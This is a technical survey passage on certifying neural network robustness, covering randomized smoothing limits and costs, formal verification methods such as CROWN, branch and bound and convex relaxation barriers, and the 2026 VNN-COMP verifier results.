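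Every legal image lies within √d/2 of a uniform mid-grey. If a class's region stays within that distance, no image in it can have a certificate once σ exceeds about 0.71, whatever the dimension. Networks trained on noise avoid this limit because they learn to label points far outside the legal range, which enlarges the regions. At σ = 0.12, noise training narrowed the range of class accuracies from 0–100% to 67–94%. At high σ, however, some regions grow too large and take space from the others. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one slightly narrowed the gap between class accuracies, but 50 copies widened it.

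### Knowing more about the classifier

All the barrier theorems concern certificates that use only class probabilities. For these certificates, the worst case is a half-space classifier. Deep networks rarely resemble one, and further measurements can rule out this worst case.

One candidate is the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which describes how fast the top class's probability changes around the image. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020), by the same group, estimates this gradient from the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the image. For a given $p_A$, the half-space classifier has the steepest possible gradient. If the measured gradient is less steep, the base classifier can't be the half-space classifier, and the certified L2 radius grows.

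In principle, using all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier could remove the barrier entirely. Their values at one point determine the classifier everywhere, so they are enough to compute where the top class keeps its majority, for any distance measure. But estimating even the full gradient takes about 10 billion noisy copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image.

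Mohapatra and colleagues therefore estimated only summary figures such as the gradient's length, using 200,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. The L2 radius improved only marginally, and the L-infinity gains on CIFAR-10 were small even with 4 million copies. The clear improvements were for L1 distance and for attacks confined to one colour channel. Better estimates would not change the L2 result much, because *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the best possible certificate from $p_A$ and the gradient, which is only modestly larger than the standard one.

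Another source of information is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The half-space classifier jumps from A to B, which a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot do. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* combines this idea with its tighter confidence intervals and reports higher certified accuracy, closer to the true robustness that attacks suggest. But bounding the network's own Lipschitz constant requires looking inside the network, and smoothing became popular because it avoids that.

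### Discarding unrealistic noisy images

Real images fill only a small part of pixel space, and noisy copies almost never land there. Some methods exploit this by reducing images to fewer dimensions. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, this improves the guarantees in theory. A simpler idea is to discard noisy copies that look invalid and count votes only among the rest.

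*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding noisy copies before counting votes can invalidate the certificate. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and "dog" wins nine out of ten of the remaining votes, its share is 0.9. But the probability that a noisy copy survives and is labeled "dog" is only 0.09, and the smoothing theorem applies to this probability. It doesn't apply to the share because changing the image also changes the share's denominator, the probability that a copy survives.

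A one-dimensional example shows the error. Suppose σ is 1, and we keep only noisy values below −1 or above 1 and label them by their sign. At the input −0.1, the negative label gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the predicted label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

The formula still holds if the retained set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The box of legal pixel values is convex, but with 150,528 values per image, almost no noisy copy lands inside it. For other sets, Khilji and colleagues offer two fixes. The simpler one keeps the discarded copies in the total when computing probabilities, and the other uses a proven limit on how widely the retained copies spread.

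Neither repair has produced larger certificates than ordinary smoothing. Of 2,000 CIFAR-style images, smoothing without a filter certified 948 at L2 radius 0.2, compared with 892 for the better repair and 725 for the simpler one. The faulty calculation greatly overstates certified accuracy. Khilji and colleagues examined AuditVotes, a published system that keeps only noisy copies on which the classifier is more than 90% confident. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the usual formula gives 60% certified accuracy for AuditVotes, while a valid calculation gives 32%. Smoothing without the filter gives 39%. Among 128 test images, they found 12 whose label changed inside the supposedly certified radius.

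### The cost of sampling

Each noisy copy requires one forward pass, a complete run of the network on one input. Most of the ImageNet results in the previous section used 10,000 to 100,000 passes per image. Adding passes is a much less effective way to enlarge the certified radius than adding noise. Even if every copy gets the same label, certifying a radius of 3σ at a 0.1% error rate takes about 5,100 passes, 4σ takes about 218,000, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

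*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces computation by weakening the guarantee. Its proxy certificate runs the network once on a noisy copy of the image and approves the image if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive, then choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves an image that the full certificate rejected.

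The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future images are approved even though an attacker has changed their prediction. This covers the worst change within the radius for each image, and only the error rate is averaged over images. To make the limit hold under attack, the method applies the smoothing formula to the error rate itself, which lowers the rate allowed during calibration. With σ = 0.5, the allowed rate falls from 5% to 1.6% at an L2 radius of 0.25 and to 0.08% at 0.75. A few hundred calibration images are too few to establish a rate as low as 0.08%, so the basic method stops working before the radius reaches 0.75.

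The table gives results on ImageNet, in percent, with 2,000 passes per image for the full certificate.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy, full certificate | Correct and approved, proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 41.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 41.1 | – | – |

The certification step falls from 1,950 passes to one. The system still needs 50 passes to choose the label by majority vote, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51, about 39 times fewer. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image restores the original share of approved images, but at radius 0.14 this takes an average of 829 passes per image. Using more passes for calibration, which is done only once, also helps. With 20,000 passes per calibration image, the proxy approved 38.9% of images for a larger model at radius 0.75, compared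 with 59.8% for the full certificate.

In exchange, the user gives up any assurance about a particular image. The error rate can exceed 5% for some classes, or with an unlucky set of calibration images. The guarantee also assumes that the original images, before any attack, resemble the calibration images, so it does not cover an attacker who can choose which images to submit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* recommends the method where a small error rate is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

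## How does a verifier prove a property for every input in a region?

Formal verification analyzes a network's weights directly, unlike randomized smoothing. It works well for L-infinity regions because they are simple boxes, but it requires a lot of computation.

### The search for a counterexample

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a condition ψ on the output. The claim to prove is

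$$\text{for every } x\in X:\quad \psi(f(x))$$

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. The property fails if the search finds one and holds if the verifier can show that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard file format in which each file defines what would count as a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing satisfies that definition.

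For robustness, X contains every image within distance ε of the original, and ψ requires the original class to score higher than every other class. The difference between two scores is linear, so a verifier can add it to the network as one more layer and then only has to bound that single number over X.

The following network is small enough to work through by hand:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad x_1,x_2\in[-1,1]$$

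The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5. This is true because y is never larger than 2, a value the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1. A verifier has to prove the bound without trying every input.

### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear formula. Finding the largest value of a linear formula under linear constraints is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

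Some ReLUs are stable, meaning they stay active, or stay inactive, over the whole region. If x₁ were between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums in the example would be positive, and y would be 2x₁. On the full square, both sums can be negative or positive, so both ReLUs are unstable. Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations a verifier may have to consider. With 300 of them, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

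Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that this difficulty is not just a weakness of the obvious method. Given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether any input satisfies them all is NP-complete. Their proof translates a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the three terms of a clause, with 1 − c standing for "not c". The network computes

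$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big)$$

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the output constraint requires the total to be n. An input that meets the constraint exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A method that could verify every ReLU network efficiently could therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP efficiently.

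The last step is to restrict the network's inputs, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x and require it to lie between 0 and ε, which they say keeps x close to 0 or 1. As printed, this does not work, because at x = 0.5 the expression is 0, which the constraint allows. The theorem still holds, because the network can instead compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the constraint can require that distance to be 0.

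The search for a counterexample is NP-complete, and anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once. Nobody knows a comparably quick way to check that no counterexample exists. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) therefore calls computing exact robustness coNP-hard, the corresponding term for proving that something does not exist.

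These results concern the worst case. Many real problems are much easier, and a cheap approximate bound is often enough to settle them.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of the values with positive weights and the lower limits of the values with negative weights.

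In the example, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is valid but too loose to prove a bound of 2.5. y could equal 4 only if both sums were 2 at once, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. Interval bounds do not account for the two neurons sharing their inputs.

This error grows quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used interval bounds instead of tighter ones for some hidden neurons to reduce communication between two GPUs. This moved the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 with six layers. Interval bounds are still useful where speed matters most, and developers can train networks for which the bounds are reasonably tight.

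### Linear bounds

A more precise method bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and u,

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.

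In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives

$$y\;\le\;\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3$$

The x₂ terms cancel because the bounds are still formulas in the original inputs. This improves the result from 4 to 3, which is still not enough.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which does the same for deep networks. To find an upper bound, it starts from the output, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear formula in the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain. If the final formula is a·x + c, and every input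 can move by up to ε from a centre x₀, then the largest value is

$$a\cdot x_0+c+\varepsilon\sum_i|a_i|$$

so the last step needs no solver. CROWN also needs l and u for each hidden neuron. It can find them by treating that neuron as if it were the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it.

The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, by bounding the curve with a line above and a line below. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, CROWN computed a certified distance in about a minute on one processor core. Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons, but it found the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, while CROWN found only a lower bound on it.

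The slope α matters wherever a neuron has a negative weight. If the example had a minus sign between its two ReLUs, the true maximum would still be 2. The bound would be 3 with α = 1 for the second neuron, but exactly 2 with α = 0. Every slope gives a valid bound, so software can safely search for a good one. A later version, α-CROWN, improves all the slopes together by following the gradient, much as training improves a network's weights.

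Some verifiers represent the same kind of approximation as a geometric shape. Using parallel upper and lower lines corresponds to a convex shape called a zonotope. In the example, the lower line is z/2 and the upper line is z/2 + 1. They give the same maximum of 3 but a minimum of −1, where the true minimum is 0. Star sets add linear constraints, which make them more precise but require more computation. The verifier nnenum switches between zonotopes and a version of star sets for images, depending on how hard the current subproblem is.

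### Exact encodings

Another approach is to give the exact problem to a general-purpose solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. They can represent a ReLU with input z and output h as "if z is at least 0 then h = z, otherwise h = 0". A solver that handles these alternatives in the standard way may try every combination of them.

Reluplex postpones splitting neurons into active and inactive cases. It gives each neuron's input and output separate variables and first solves the linear constraints as if the two were unrelated. It then repairs the neurons whose output does not match their input, and splits a neuron only if repeated repairs fail. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the solver also derives new limits on the variables, which often show that a neuron must be active or inactive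 and so does not need to be split. In the worst case, the number of cases is still exponential.

Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that the system always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

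Mixed-integer programming, which allows some variables to take only whole values, offers a different encoding. Each unstable ReLU gets a switch a, equal to 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a)$$

The constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and to be 0 when a = 0. For the example, a solver would return the exact maximum, 2.

If a can be any fraction between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities in this encoding together allow exactly the values of h at or below CROWN's upper line. The resulting linear problem is a relaxation, meaning it allows all the values the network can produce and some it can't. For each neuron, the allowed pairs of z and h form a triangle, bounded below by h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Tighter bounds l and u shrink the triangle, so exact solvers also benefit from fast bound propagation.

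### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines easily computed bounds with exact case splitting. It first computes a bound for the whole region. If that bound does not settle the property, it picks an unstable ReLU and treats the active and inactive cases separately. It splits a case again only if that case's bound is still too loose.

The linear bound for the example was 3, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

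- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0. Then y is just the second ReLU, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂. Using the upper line for the second gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier therefore splits this case on the sign of x₁ − x₂.
  - If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ is negative, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

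Every input belongs to one of the three final cases, and y is at most 2 in each of them, which proves the property. The verifier did not have to split the case where x₁ + x₂ is negative. In a large network, settling a case early can avoid an enormous number of further splits.

Each split also adds a constraint on the inputs, which the bounds above did not need but which often helps. Older verifiers passed these constraints to a linear programming solver, which is slow on large networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include them in bound propagation. Suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on x₁ + 2x₂ in the case where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Over the full square the maximum is 3. The method subtracts a multiple of the constrained quantity:

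$$x_1+2x_2\;\le\;x_1+2x_2-\beta\,(x_1+x_2),\qquad \beta\ge 0$$

This is valid because x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this case, so the subtraction can only raise the right-hand side. With β = 0.5, the bound is 2. With β = 1, only x₂ remains and the bound is 1, which is exact. As with α, any permitted value of β gives a valid bound, so the software can improve β by gradient steps. GPUs can do this for thousands of cases at once. Wang and colleagues report that this method is up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

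The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines these methods. It optimises the slopes, splits neurons where the bounds are too loose, and uses mixed-integer programming on some of the smaller networks. The choice of neuron strongly affects the running time, so verifiers estimate how much each split would improve the bound. For networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks with five, splitting the input region often works better than splitting neurons.

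### The convex relaxation barrier

Better bounds mean fewer splits, but a large family of relaxation methods shares a limit on how good its bounds can be. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a method relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the range of that neuron's own input, its bound cannot be better than that of the linear program built from the triangles. The same limit applies to several methods that use the problem's dual, an equivalent formulation that optimises multipliers instead of neuron values.

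The limit for the worked example is 3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both sums equal 1, and the triangles allow each ReLU to output 1.5, although the true output is 1. For one neuron alone, 1.5 is reasonable, because if its input were 2 in three cases out of four and −2 in the fourth, its input would average 1 and its output 1.5. But the two sums can't both be 2 in three cases out of four, because whenever one is 2 the other is 0. No set of constraints that treats each neuron separately can express this relationship.

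To see how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the best such relaxation exactly for many small networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table covers networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The L-infinity limit is 0.1, and the figures are percentages of test images, including those that the network misclassifies without any attack.

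| Training | Attack succeeds | Exact solver, not proved robust | Best relaxation, not proved robust | Fast relaxation, not proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.9 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Training for a linear relaxation | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

For the adversarially trained network, the best relaxation left 61.6% of images unproved, compared with 71.3% for a much faster version. The exact solver, given an hour per image, left 34.4%. Most of the gap between the faster version and the exact solver therefore comes from relaxing neurons separately rather than from solving the relaxation approximately. The barrier hardly matters for the second network, whose training had already made such relaxations tight.

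Rewriting a network does not always avoid the problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) finds no fundamental limit for functions of a single input. However, Mao and colleagues cite a proof that even for the maximum of two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the function.

### Getting past the barrier

One remedy still considers a single neuron, but relates its output directly to the neurons that feed into it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation of this kind. In the worked example it allows two new inequalities:

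$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)\le 1+x_2,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\le 1-x_2$$

Both hold because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is 2, which proves the property without splitting. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a verifier adds only those that seem useful.

Multi-neuron constraints limit several neurons jointly. In the example, the constraint that the two ReLU outputs add up to at most 2 would be enough. To find such constraints, a verifier has to work out which combinations of outputs a group of neurons can produce, which takes much more computation as the group grows. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) uses approximate constraints for small groups and verifies up to 14% more images on ReLU networks than earlier methods.

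Cutting planes are more general still. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes part of the relaxation without excluding any values the network can produce. It can involve neurons from any layer, along with the switches of the mixed-integer encoding. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a commercial solver to generate cuts on CPUs while branch and bound runs on a GPU. The GPU adds new cuts to its bounds as they arrive, so it never waits for the solver.

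On 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, the cuts reduced the average number of cases from about 208,000 to 2,600 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. Most of the 118 seconds came from three properties that reached the one-hour time limit. Excluding those three, the average without cuts was about 10 seconds, so the cuts helped mainly on the hardest problems. On a larger, adversarially trained network, cuts raised the share of images proved robust from 46.5% to 48.5%, while the time per image rose from 32 to 58 seconds. Known attacks failed on 65% of the images, so 16.5% were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

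A tighter relaxation can even make a verifier worse, because each case takes longer and the verifier has time for fewer of them. On one network in the same experiments, branch and bound with multi-neuron constraints proved 35% of images robust at 140 seconds per image, while branch and bound with ordinary linear bounds proved 41.5% at 50 seconds per image.

Nor do multi-neuron constraints remove the need to split. Mao and colleagues prove that even the best possible joint constraints on whole layers fail for some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. One of their examples has a first layer with two outputs:

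$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1.5x_2-0.5),\qquad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+1.5x_2-0.5)$$

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. For x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, its minimum is 1. The first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never (1, 1). A convex relaxation that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also include their midpoint (1, 1), where the final result is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot rule this point out, so no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can prove a lower bound above 0.

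Constraints that span several layers also fail to give exact answers for other networks, no matter how many layers they cover. A verifier can get exact answers by splitting the input region into convex pieces, or by adding ReLUs that make the relaxation exact without changing the network's function. Adding ReLUs works only with multi-neuron constraints, because rewriting a network cannot, in general, make single-neuron relaxations exact.

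## How large are the networks that can be verified now?

In 2026 the leading verifier proved every property it was given for an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants that a network learns). But it left more than a third of the properties undecided for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Both results come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 scores in detail.

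### How the competition works

An instance is one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one classifier with 100 test images. Thirteen tools entered the competition in 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track of six less popular benchmarks added 245.

The organisers run all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses one of three machines, one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU and two with a single GPU each. Ten of the thirteen tools used the machine with 24 GB of GPU memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours (two benchmarks went over). The average limit in the regular track was 141 seconds per instance.

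A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than about 94% of the guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 18 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit.

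### The 2026 results

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 instances and scored 2,279 points with no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of its methods were already known, including zonotopes, slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming, but its developers think its GPU solver for branch and bound may be new. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, which runs without a GPU, settled 1,378 instances and came eleventh.

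Building a competitive verifier has evidently become much quicker, but Vibecheck did not get much further than α,β-CROWN on the hard benchmarks. On one set of 200 image-classification instances, Vibecheck settled 158 and α,β-CROWN settled 160. On another, Vibecheck settled 178 and α,β-CROWN settled 177. The two programs share most of their methods, so they are probably limited by those methods rather than by the quality of their code.

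SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a standard attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. On a machine without a GPU, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Most of the counterexamples were easy to find, but most of the proofs needed case splitting or at least faster hardware.

### Parameter count is a poor guide

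The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on ten of the 24 regular benchmarks, ordered by the size of the largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generator (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
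| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
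| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the regular track, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values. When only one pixel can change, most neurons stay stable, so the verifier has few cases to consider. For the properties that cover the whole image, the benchmark's description does not give the size of the allowed change. The 18 proofs therefore show that bounds can be computed through a network of this size, but not that VGG-16 is robust to changes an attacker would use.

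The parameter count of the lattice networks is inflated by zeros. The networks naturally have several parallel paths, which many tools don't support, so the designer stacked the paths into ordinary layers and filled the gaps with zeros. The networks have only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 instances.

The ACAS Xu networks were the best-known example in early verification work. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

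The smallest network in the table, LSNC-ReLU, was among the harder ones for most tools. Its properties concern the stability of a drone's controller over a wide range of flight states, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them.

A tool can also settle a high share of instances without proving any of them. The traffic sign networks round their weights or internal values to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of these instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the remaining nine.

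Verification tools left the most instances unresolved on vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from the attention layers that language models also use. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. These properties allow an L-infinity change of only 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark contains few if any instances with known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

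### What makes an instance hard

The number of unstable neurons affects how hard a network is to verify more than the total number does. The ReluSplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function with fewer stable ReLUs. This doesn't change whether a property holds, but makes it harder to prove or disprove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances, which include original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT settled 94.

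The size of the input region largely determines how many neurons are unstable. The MetaRoom benchmark for indoor robots includes networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the allowed changes correspond to camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances.

The number of inputs determines whether a verifier can split the input region. Cutting each of five input ranges in half gives 32 smaller boxes, and a GPU can bound all of them at once. Doing the same with 3,072 inputs would give 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, boxes. Verifiers therefore split neurons when the input is an image, and the difficulty then depends largely on the number of unstable neurons.

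Attention adds a difficulty that ReLU networks do not have. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear, but an attention layer multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, and no finite number of splits makes a product linear. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The tightest linear upper bounds on their product are

$$xy\le x-y+1,\qquad xy\le y-x+1$$

At x = y = 0, both bounds allow a product of 1, although the true product is 0. Splitting the range of x at zero reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5, and splitting each half again reduces it to 0.25, but further splits never eliminate it. The softmax function, which turns the results into shares that add up to 1, is also hard to bound tightly because it divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials. Each layer passes its error on to the next, so a transformer with two or three layers can be harder to verify than a ReLU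 network with 50 times as many parameters.

### Who chooses the problems

A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the teams themselves propose many of the candidates. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with outside partners, and these seven contain 30% of the instances. The developers don't seem to have chosen easy problems for their own tool, since 147 of the 209 instances it left unresolved are in those seven benchmarks.

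A more important bias is that benchmark designers choose networks that verifiers have some chance of handling. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler form of normalisation than usual. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network. The CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps two of the four networks from its 2022 version.

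Other choices make the results look worse than they would on ordinary data. For the transformers, the designers removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded and every image that a basic version of CROWN could easily prove robust. Both kinds are quick to settle, so α,β-CROWN would probably settle well over 62% of unselected images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also leave out images that basic CROWN can prove robust. Another benchmark deliberately includes images on which α,β-CROWN had already run for 1,000 seconds without an answer. None of these rates is a certified accuracy, because the instances are not a random sample of test images.

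One easy benchmark, safeNLP, raises the overall figure. It supplies almost a third of all regular instances, and its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91%.

### Compared with 2025

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances. It settled 589 more in 2026, mostly because there were more benchmarks. All 16 benchmarks from the 2025 regular track returned in 2026, some in revised form. On those 16, α,β-CROWN settled 2,615 of 2,709 instances in 2026, only 40 more than the year before. Vibecheck settled 2,596 of them, slightly more than α,β-CROWN had when it won in 2025. Because some of the instances changed, differences this small are a poor measure of progress.

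The clearer change is that several tools can now attempt a wider range of networks. Seven of the eight benchmarks added to the regular track, including VGG-16 and the vision transformers, were in the extended track in 2025, when fewer than half the teams supported them. α,β-CROWN settled 83% of the instances in the eight added benchmarks, compared with 97% in the 16 older ones.

### Spreading the work over two GPUs

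Memory also limits how large a network a verifier can handle. Standard software keeps all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the software library behind α,β-CROWN and adapted two techniques for training large models to split this data between two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound coefficients across GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested it on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has about a billion weights, nearly eight times as many as VGG-16. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. Splitting the computation doesn't loosen the bounds for this shallow network, but it does for deeper ones, where the method relies partly on interval bounds.

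The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Each GPU keeps half of every layer and fetches the other half just before using that layer. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. With four layers of 8,192 neurons, peak memory per GPU fell from 14.8 to 9.8 GB, and with eight layers of 4,096 neurons it fell by 39%. For layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer, the overhead of exchanging data outweighed the memory saved.

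These savings apply when the verifier computes bounds once for the whole region. They largely disappear during branch and bound, because the verifier then stores a separate set of slopes for every case it is working on. In one test, a digit classifier had 1.5 MB of weights, but the search took 1,537 MB on a single GPU and 1,541 MB on each GPU when two were used. One of the competition's vision transformers has 0.3 MB of weights and needed 1,020 MB per GPU. For the larger CIFAR-100 network, the weights took about 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB.

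Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs. They also suggest giving each GPU its own part of the input region to speed up the search. In the worst case, however, doubling the number of GPUs makes up for only one more unstable neuron.

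## Can a network be designed so that its robustness is easy to prove?

Salman and colleagues showed experimentally that the right training can make a network much easier to verify. To plan for verification, developers can either train an ordinary network so that a verifier's bounds are tight or build a network from layers that cannot amplify a change to the input.

### Putting the bounds in the loss

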